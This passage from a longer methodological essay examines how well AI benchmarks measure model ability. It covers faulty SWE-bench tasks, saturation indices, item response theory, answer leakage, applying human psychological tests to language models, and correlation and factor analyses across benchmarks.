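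A model can exceed that limit if it has learned what the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. Suppose that model A solves 95% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. It passes 397 tasks and scores 79.4%. Model B solves only 90% of the sound tasks but has memorized enough to pass 31 faulty ones. It passes 407 tasks and scores 81.4%, so it ranks above model A despite being worse at programming.

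As models improve, faulty tasks can account for a larger share of their failures. A model that scores 30% fails 350 tasks, and at most 82 of those failures, less than a quarter, can come from the faulty tasks. A model that scores 80% fails 100 tasks, and the faulty ones could account for 82 of them. Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In an audit of image-recognition tests, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that automated judges considered mislabelled. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult expert questions, raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been wrong.

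Faulty items can also make scores too high. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. A reader therefore can't correct a published score using only the number of broken tasks, and also needs a record of which tasks the model passed.

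### When the top scores bunch together

The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified was not unusual. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. They measured the bunching in 60 text benchmarks with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

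S is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. For a 500-item test on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, S is 0.85 (highly saturated) with the square root but 0.03 (low) with all 500 items. When the researchers used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

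Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with secret test items were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four with secret items, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.

When a benchmark saturates, the top scores may bunch together because the models have mastered the task, because there are too few items to separate the models, or because no honest solution can pass the remaining items. To find out which, somebody has to read the items that the best models still fail.

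### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can do such checks only if they know how each model did on each item. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the results of reviews, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner items. The same rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks, such as the internal coding test on which OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing the test's contents.

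*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should routinely publish the items, the test conditions, and each model's answers and scores. The researchers built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, and used it to study a task from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning problems. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. If the task measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should make no difference. But when the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, items with the same answer largely fell together. One group contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only items whose answer was "wolf". Some models apparently did well partly because they tended to name certain animals.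 A reviewer reading the items one at a time would probably have approved them.

One objection to publishing items is that it makes contamination worse. The authors reply that developers could use the published items to filter their training data, and that testers could delay the release or restrict access. As a compromise, testers could withhold the questions and publish only a table of which models matched the answer key on which items, which is all that Land and Bikel's method for finding suspicious items needs. The other common objection is the extra work, but the models have already produced the answers, so most of what remains is formatting and checking.

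### What a flawless test would leave open

If OpenAI repaired every faulty task in SWE-bench Verified and reviewers approved all 500, the measurement reading would have passed a test it could easily have failed, as the sycophancy reading did. It would still need more support, because reviewers can judge what an item requires but, as with bAbI, can't see how a model reached its answer.

Reviewers cannot establish a causal or predictive reading from benchmark questions alone, because the questions don't show how developers trained a model or how well it performs in real use.

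## What statistical models of individual answers can show about ability

Psychologists developed item response models to estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The data form a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer or a 0 for each wrong one. The model represents the whole table approximately, using a few numbers per row and column. Land and Bikel used such a model to find errors in answer keys. Estimating ability is harder because experts can't check an estimate directly, as they can a suspicious answer key.

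### From answers to abilities

The simplest item response model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. The two-parameter version adds the item's discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For an item with b = 0 and a = 1, the chance that an AI model with θ = 1 answers correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The chance is 0.5 for a model with θ = 0 and 0.27 for one with θ = −1. Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. If a were 2, the chances at θ = 1 and θ = −1 would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the item would separate those two models better. For multiple-choice items, testers often add a minimum chance of guessing correctly. With a minimum of 0.25, the 0.73 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 0.80.

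A computer estimates the unobserved values θ, b and a by searching for those that make the actual table of right and wrong answers most probable. Truong and Koyejo prove that in Rasch's version, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. Two models that each resolve 300 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified therefore get the same θ, whichever issues they resolved. When discrimination varies, an item with a = 2 counts twice as much towards θ as an item with a = 1. Anyone who ranks models by plain accuracy in effect assumes that every item discriminates equally well.

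### What the formula assumes

The formula has a single θ for each model, so it assumes that the items all draw on one ability, or on several that rise and fall together. A model with a higher θ must then have a better chance of passing each item. The usual fitting method also assumes that answers are independent once we know the model's ability, so learning that it passed item 12 should not change our estimate of its chances on item 13. Finally, each item must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every model, which is what measurement invariance means here.

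The first two assumptions fail badly on some benchmarks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It extended Rasch's formula by placing models and items on a map, where a shorter distance between a model and an item means a better chance of a correct answer. Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. On Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite.

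Those two models scored 48.8% and 51.2% on the task, so Rasch's formula would give them nearly the same ability. But each model's results are what it would get by giving the same answer to every item. A tendency to answer "Yes" is a separate trait from any skill at the puzzles, so even among models of equal skill, success on one item whose correct answer is "Yes" predicts success on another.

Such tendencies can affect rankings. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer option was correct, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

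Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that the adjusted ranking is the true one. They had 17 models choose between labelled options (A, B, C and so on) and adjusted the ranking for each model's results with particular labels. The adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one made without labels from 0.98 to 0.88. Items with different correct answers may also require different skills, in which case the adjustment removes some differences in skill along with the bias.

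### Fixing the scale

If we add 100 to every θ and every b, no prediction changes, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A model with θ = 101 still has a 0.73 chance of correctly answering an item with b = 100. The zero point is therefore a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale, and θ = 0 does not mean "no ability".

The unit is a convention too. If we double every θ and b and halve every a, the first example becomes 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1, and the chance is still 0.73. It makes no sense to call a model with θ = 2 twice as able as one with θ = 1. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every θ, b and a leaves the chances unchanged. Testers therefore require most or all discriminations to be positive.

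A common solution is to set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This works within one analysis, but the zero point depends on which models were included. If one team analyses models from 2024 and another analyses models from 2026, both averages will be 0, however much the models have improved.

### Linking different tests

When two models take different tests, the one with the higher score may be better or may have had the easier test. Separating these explanations requires some overlap, and *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) describes two ways to create it, both from human testing: include some of the same items in both tests, or give both tests to some of the same test-takers. Suppose the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 in one analysis and 1.0 in the other, and both analyses use units of the same size. Subtracting 0.8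 from every ability (θ) and item difficulty (b) in the second analysis puts the two sets of estimates on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared models to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of items:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Suppose a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's capability is then one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is two units harder. If another model was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts that it would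 score 88% on the easier one.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The estimated capability was 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. No single benchmark could have shown this rise, because the early models would have failed almost all of a hard test and the later ones would have passed almost all of an easy one.

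Real models are more specialised than the single scale implies, since on that scale a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Specialisation can also distort the links between tests. If the only models that have taken both a coding test and an image test are unusually good at coding, the coding test will look easier relative to the image test than it really is. Any model that has taken only the coding test will then get a capability estimate that is too low.

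The scale also depends on how tests are divided into benchmarks. Because Ho and colleagues used average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had used different scaffolds for different models. The formula still fitted the data fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This fit is good enough for tracking progress over several years, but a small difference in C is weak evidence that one model is better than another at a particular job.

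### Why a consistent score can still be wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between test-takers rather than measurement error, so it depends on which test-takers are compared. A 60% score on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability is 15² / (15² + 2.2²), or 0.98. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 1² / (1² + 2.2²), or 0.17. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a benchmark is highly reliable even though most of the variation in scores among the leading models is noise.

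A measurement reading depends on reliable scores, but reliability alone does not establish it. A model that answered "Yes" to every Web of Lies item would get the same score on every run, but that score would not measure its reasoning.

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) found a similar problem when using AI answers to try out a questionnaire. Its 14 items ask people how well they can do things such as send files or scan for malware. Song and Hong used survey answers from 6,245 South Korean adults and asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to answer as 1,300 invented people with matching age, education, region and sex. The AI answers were very consistent across items, with a Cronbach's alpha (a common measure of reliability) of about 0.94.

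The AI answers used the lowest of the four response categories only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% to 21.5% for real people. Among real people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest category for every question about computers, while none of the simulated people did. A developer who trusted the AI answers would have merged the two lowest categories. In the human data, merging them would have given a quarter of the respondents the lowest possible score on the computer questions, with no way to tell them apart.

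### When an item is easier for some models

Suppose that an item has b = 0 and a = 1, and that some models with θ = −1 memorised its answer during training. A model with that ability should pass the item about 27% of the time, but the models that memorised the answer pass it 95% of the time, as if its difficulty were about −3.9. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing the same item.

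One way to find such items is to measure how surprising the answers are. For each answer, the tester calculates

z = (X − P) / √(P(1 − P))

where X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. If an item behaves as predicted, z² averages 1. Among models with a predicted chance of 27% and an actual pass rate of 95%, it averages about 2.6. If a fifth of the models tested were like this and the rest behaved normally, the average for the item would be about 1.3, which is the level at which Truong and Koyejo recommend a closer look. The tester doesn't have to know which models saw the answer.

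A tester who suspects that certain models have seen an item's answer, such as all those trained after the benchmark's release, can compare them with the others directly. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts models into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of passing the item within each band. At θ = −1, the odds are 0.27 to 0.73 for a model that hasn't seen the answer and 0.95 to 0.05 for one that has, a ratio of about 52. Truong and Koyejo flag an item when either group's odds are more than 1.5 times the other's.

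Both methods rely on estimates of ability, which come from the same set of items. Suppose that leaked material made every item on the benchmark two units easier for the exposed models. Since

θ − (b − 2) = (θ + 2) − b

their answers would look exactly like those of models with two more units of ability. No calculation based on those answers alone could tell the two cases apart. The tester needs anchor items that are known to work the same way for both groups, and the grounds for trusting them must come from elsewhere. For example, somebody may have written them after the models' training ended. If the anchors have leaked, the exposed models look more able than they are, and the items that did not leak look unfairly hard for them.

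Translated benchmarks pose the same problem. A model may do worse in Swahili because its Swahili is weaker or because the translator made some items harder. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on translations of a mathematics benchmark, MGSM, and a general knowledge benchmark, Global MMLU. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages.

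Of the remaining items, an average of 48.3% on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. For Swahili, the share on Global MMLU was 69%. Across the items that differed significantly, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by roughly 38 percentage points.

These figures depend on the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues had to choose from the same data. The anchors kept their positions relative to the other items, but this doesn't guarantee that translation left them unchanged. For discrimination, the researchers could not find a set of anchors. The results are still strong evidence against treating a translated benchmark as the same test, because it seems unlikely that a different choice of anchors would make so many shifts disappear.

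A flagged item is not always faulty. Models trained heavily on computer code may do better on a programming item than other models of the same overall ability because they are better at programming. In that case, the assumption of a single ability is wrong.

### Can a test for people measure a language model?

The objection to giving language models tests designed for people also concerns measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a model's score on such a test cannot be interpreted like a person's unless someone shows that the items work the same way for both.

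Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a human sample, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only 6%. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

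Similar average scores are weak evidence that a model and people share a trait. Personality questionnaires include items that are scored in reverse, so someone who picks 4 out of 5 for both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets a 4 and a 2, for an average of 3. The human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that picks the same option regardless of the question can therefore seem to have an ordinary human personality.

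This is good evidence that the questionnaire does not work on repeated runs of GPT-4, but weaker evidence about differences between models. The human loading reflects differences between people, while GPT-4's reflects random variation in a single model's answers. GPT-4's loading could therefore be low even if the questionnaire distinguished well between models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

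The evidence on school and college tests is mixed. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) reports that item estimates based on GPT-3.5's answers to college algebra questions correlated at 0.87 with estimates based on people's answers, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations that were probably too low for judging individual items, and some strongly negative ones for history. Large models were good at picking the right answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers would tempt people. Even a correlation of 0.87 does not establish invariance, because items can keep roughly the same order of difficulty while some of them work quite differently for models than for people.

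The best case for using human tests on language models rests on validating the tests again with the models' own answers, rather than assuming that their validation in people carries over. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) attempts this by checking whether the answers are reliable, agree with other tests of the same trait, differ from tests of other traits, and relate to outside criteria. It accepts a trait only if the answers pass every check.

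This meets much of the objection, since Sühr and colleagues ask for this kind of new validation. Passing such validation would not prove that a model has the same trait as people, but it could justify using the test to compare models or predict their behaviour. It would be safer to avoid the published wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends writing several equivalent versions of each item, because a model that responds differently to them may be recalling text from its training.

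### Shorter and adaptive tests

Item response models can also save money, because some items reveal more about a given model than others. In the two-parameter model, an item contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability contributes 0.25, while one that is three units too easy or too hard contributes about 0.045. A hundred well-matched items therefore give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.47 for a hundred items that are three units off.

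An adaptive test estimates ability (θ) after each answer and then chooses the most informative remaining item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this method to language models. The method may reduce the effect of mislabelled items, which tend to have low discrimination and therefore count for less.

Testing models on different sets of items makes them harder to compare directly, according to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026). Some methods also need good records of earlier models' results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the alternative of testing every model on the same informative subset, which may give less accurate results for some models.

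A more complicated statistical model does not always produce a better short test. Dhar and colleagues used statistical models to choose half the items in each test, then checked how well scores on those items ranked AI models not used in the selection. On the mathematics benchmark, the ranking from the half chosen with the Rasch model had a correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking, compared with about 0.96 for a random half. On Global MMLU, a statistical model that included difficulty, discrimination and guessing reached only 0.69, about the same as random selection.

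These studies evaluate a short test by how closely it reproduces the results of the full benchmark. For instance, *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) treats the ability estimated from all the items as the true ability. This is reasonable for checking whether a test uses more items than it needs, but it can't reveal a fault in the full benchmark. If leaked answers have distorted the full benchmark's ranking, a short test that reproduces that ranking perfectly will be distorted in the same way.

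### Why good predictions do not show what θ is

Fifty AI models with no programming skill could still differ in how many of a coding benchmark's published fixes they had memorised. Those that had memorised the most would pass the most items, and the items whose fixes appeared on the fewest websites would be the hardest. A two-parameter item response model could fit these answers very well and correctly predict answers the researchers had set aside. Its θ would measure exposure to leaked fixes, even if the developer called it "coding ability".

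Model size is a more realistic alternative explanation. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for size, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Size and ability may both explain the scores, since a larger model may do better because it reasons better. But if θ mostly tracks size, a good statistical fit doesn't justify calling θ reasoning rather than knowledge or fluency.

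There may be no single ability for θ to measure. Truong and Koyejo contrast the usual view, in which one ability causes success on many items, with a network view, in which separate skills support one another directly, as when arithmetic helps with algebra and algebra helps with physics. Under either view, models that pass one item can be more likely to pass others, and θ can summarise that pattern. But θ represents a cause of the answers only under the first view, and Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires it to do so.

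This may not matter for a predictive reading. Ho and colleagues' capability scores are closely related (R² = 0.85) to METR's "time horizons", which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people.

Better predictions do not establish what a statistical model measures, which matters a great deal for a measurement reading. Luo and colleagues predicted held-out answers better in all ten of their tests when they added their map to a simpler statistical model. But they still had to read the questions to discover that some clusters on the map consisted of questions with the same answer.

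## What correlations between benchmarks show about what they measure

If a benchmark measures programming ability, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other programming tests and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as history. Psychologists call the first pattern convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence. Kearns explains that both are necessary because, if mathematics scores correlate as strongly with history scores as with other mathematics scores, there is no reason to think they reflect mathematical ability rather than how well models do on benchmarks in general.

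### Traits and methods

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. Tests of one trait should correlate strongly even if their methods differ, and more strongly than tests of different traits. If tests of different traits correlate strongly whenever they share a method, the method is affecting the scores.

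In an invented example, AI models take tests of reasoning and of knowledge, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. Every score has a variance of 1 and consists of

score = 0.5 × ability + 0.8 × skill with the format + noise

where the two abilities, the two format skills and the noise are all unrelated. Two tests then correlate at 0.5² = 0.25 if they share only an ability and at 0.8² = 0.64 if they share only a format.

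| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written | 0.25 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.64 | 0 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Two multiple-choice tests of reasoning might correlate at 0.89, with 0.25 of that coming from reasoning and 0.64 from the shared format. Without a reasoning test in another format, a tester can't discover how much the format contributes and might conclude that both tests measure reasoning very well.

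### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. They selected public benchmarks that a computer could score from a review of safety benchmarks and from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. Seventeen tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They gave 53 models from 31 families up to 1,000 items from each benchmark.

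They couldn't fill in a complete table of traits and methods, because benchmark makers rarely test the same ability in several formats and often describe their aims loosely. Instead, they gave the same label to benchmarks with similar stated aims. One benchmark was supposed to test "safety discrimination capabilities" and another was a "content safety dataset", so they labeled both "safety detection". Labels this broad can cover benchmarks that measure different things for good reasons.

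The researchers then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the median one and four because the scores depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For example, the instructions for bAbI specified a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 items required two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

Desai and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. This correlation compares how two benchmarks rank the same models, and a value of −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

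They also compared individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted two versions of Rasch's item response formula to the rest. One version gave each AI model a single ability, θ, for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, the second θ should hardly improve predictions of the hidden answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

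### Safety benchmarks often disagree

Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models similarly. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The analysis of individual answers showed the same pattern. Adding a second θ improved AUC by 0.032 for pairs of benchmarks with the same safety label and by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label.

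A company that reports one bias benchmark therefore has little basis for claiming that its model is generally less biased than others, because another bias benchmark might rank the models differently. But weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which combines five signs that don't have to rise and fall together. If bias is a composite of this kind, a benchmark may measure one part of it well. The company would then have to say which part, and test the others before making claims about bias as a whole.

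### Capability benchmarks are hard to tell apart

By contrast, two capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label, excluding summarisation, which was distinct. Adding a second θ improved AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. If the labels corresponded to separate abilities, the mixed pairs should have improved the most.

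Reasoning benchmarks thus have good convergent evidence but almost no discriminant evidence, so a high score on one is about as good a sign of knowledge as of reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct inside a language model, because the two will correlate across models if every developer improves both at once.

A single tendency to refuse could explain the results for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, which seemed to show clearly that the two measure different things. Over-refusal benchmarks check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42, and adding a second θ improved AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing of concepts. A single tendency to refuse could produce this pattern because it would raise one score and lower the other. Rasch's formula can't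 represent that with one θ, since a higher θ can only improve scores. The researchers reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for refusal or over-refusal. Reporting both scores still makes sense, because a model can do well on refusal by refusing everything and on over-refusal by refusing nothing.

### How much of the agreement comes from format?

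Some bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, so traits and methods can be compared directly. If "gender bias" is one trait, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different targets on the same benchmark than between scores for the same target on different benchmarks. A model's gender-bias score therefore depends much more on the benchmark than on any general gender bias.

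They also looked at scoring methods, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They ran a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks, based on whether the benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between model-graded tests and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero.

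This second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the model-graded tests in it are refusal tests. Most of the pairs that share a format but not a concept consist of a reasoning benchmark and a comprehension benchmark, which may correlate because they require similar abilities. The most informative case is the one refusal benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions. As in the invented example, it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

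### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one item, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons poorly.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The same check strongly supported keeping OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, in its original category, so the check does not reclassify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

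Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that BBQ could pass this check without correlating very strongly with reasoning. But the wording of its items makes the explanation plausible. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result in the launch materials for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. An improvement could mean that a new model is less biased, or that it is better at noticing when a question has no answer. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies report it less often.

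A different problem affects a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, in which models use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test compares these predictions across groups. Models that scored higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on it, possibly because they had learned more about real income inequalities.

Most of these results do not depend on older models. When the researchers split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main findings held in both groups. The OR-Bench result had the same direction but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models.

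### One factor or several?

If most capability benchmarks correlate with one another, a single unobserved variable might account for the whole pattern. Factor analysis is a way to look for such variables, called factors. With one factor, the model for each benchmark is

score = λ × F + e

F is the AI model's value on the factor, and e is everything specific to the benchmark, including chance. The loading λ measures how strongly the score depends on the factor. If the scores and F each have a variance of 1, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the actual correlations. If one factor leaves too much unexplained, the analyst adds another.

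In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman used this kind of reasoning to argue that people have a general intelligence. His evidence was that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. In human samples, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores.

In the first major study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. They found three factors rather than a single dominant one, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), which is hard to reconcile with a single ability. BBQ's loading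 of 1.01 on the reasoning factor gave Desai and colleagues the hypothesis they later confirmed with other models.

But the sample was very small for this method. The three-factor model also scored 0.70 on a fit index that runs from 0 to 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample of 591 language models and 12 tests. They expected to find four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but a statistical model with those four abilities gave impossible estimates. A statistical model with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted well. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation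 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on 10 common benchmarks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could underlie them. Four of their tasks directly tested how well models predict text, while Ilić and Gignac used no such tests. The number of factors depends on which tests researchers include, and similar tests tend to produce one strong factor. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests do, which may have inflated the general factor.

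### Is the general factor just model size?

Language models differ in parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, which has no equivalent in people. Larger models tend to score higher, so tests can correlate merely because the models differ in size. If scores on two tests each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In a factor analysis of the scores alone, this correlation will appear as a common factor.

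Kearns examined the problem using results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors together explained. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

The alternative, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It has two levels:

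ability = w × log(size) + remainder

adjusted score = λ₁ × ability₁ + … + λ₅ × ability₅ + error

In the first equation, each of five abilities grows with model size at its own rate, w, but models of the same size can still differ in ability. The second equation relates the abilities to the scores and allows for variation specific to each task. The score adjustment accounts for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%.

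In the new model, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. The first involved simple tasks such as counting objects, the second involved logical steps and sarcasm, and the third involved keeping track of several changes in a row. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size and that modelling size shows it to be illusory.

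The results do not support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the adjusted scores but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So the adjustment for guessing and the S-shaped curve removed the dominant factor, whether or not the model included size. Even in the full model, all three large factors correlated with size.

Adding size improved two measures of fit that balance accuracy against complexity. One of them, the Akaike information criterion, fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But measures of how closely the model reproduced the correlations got slightly worse.

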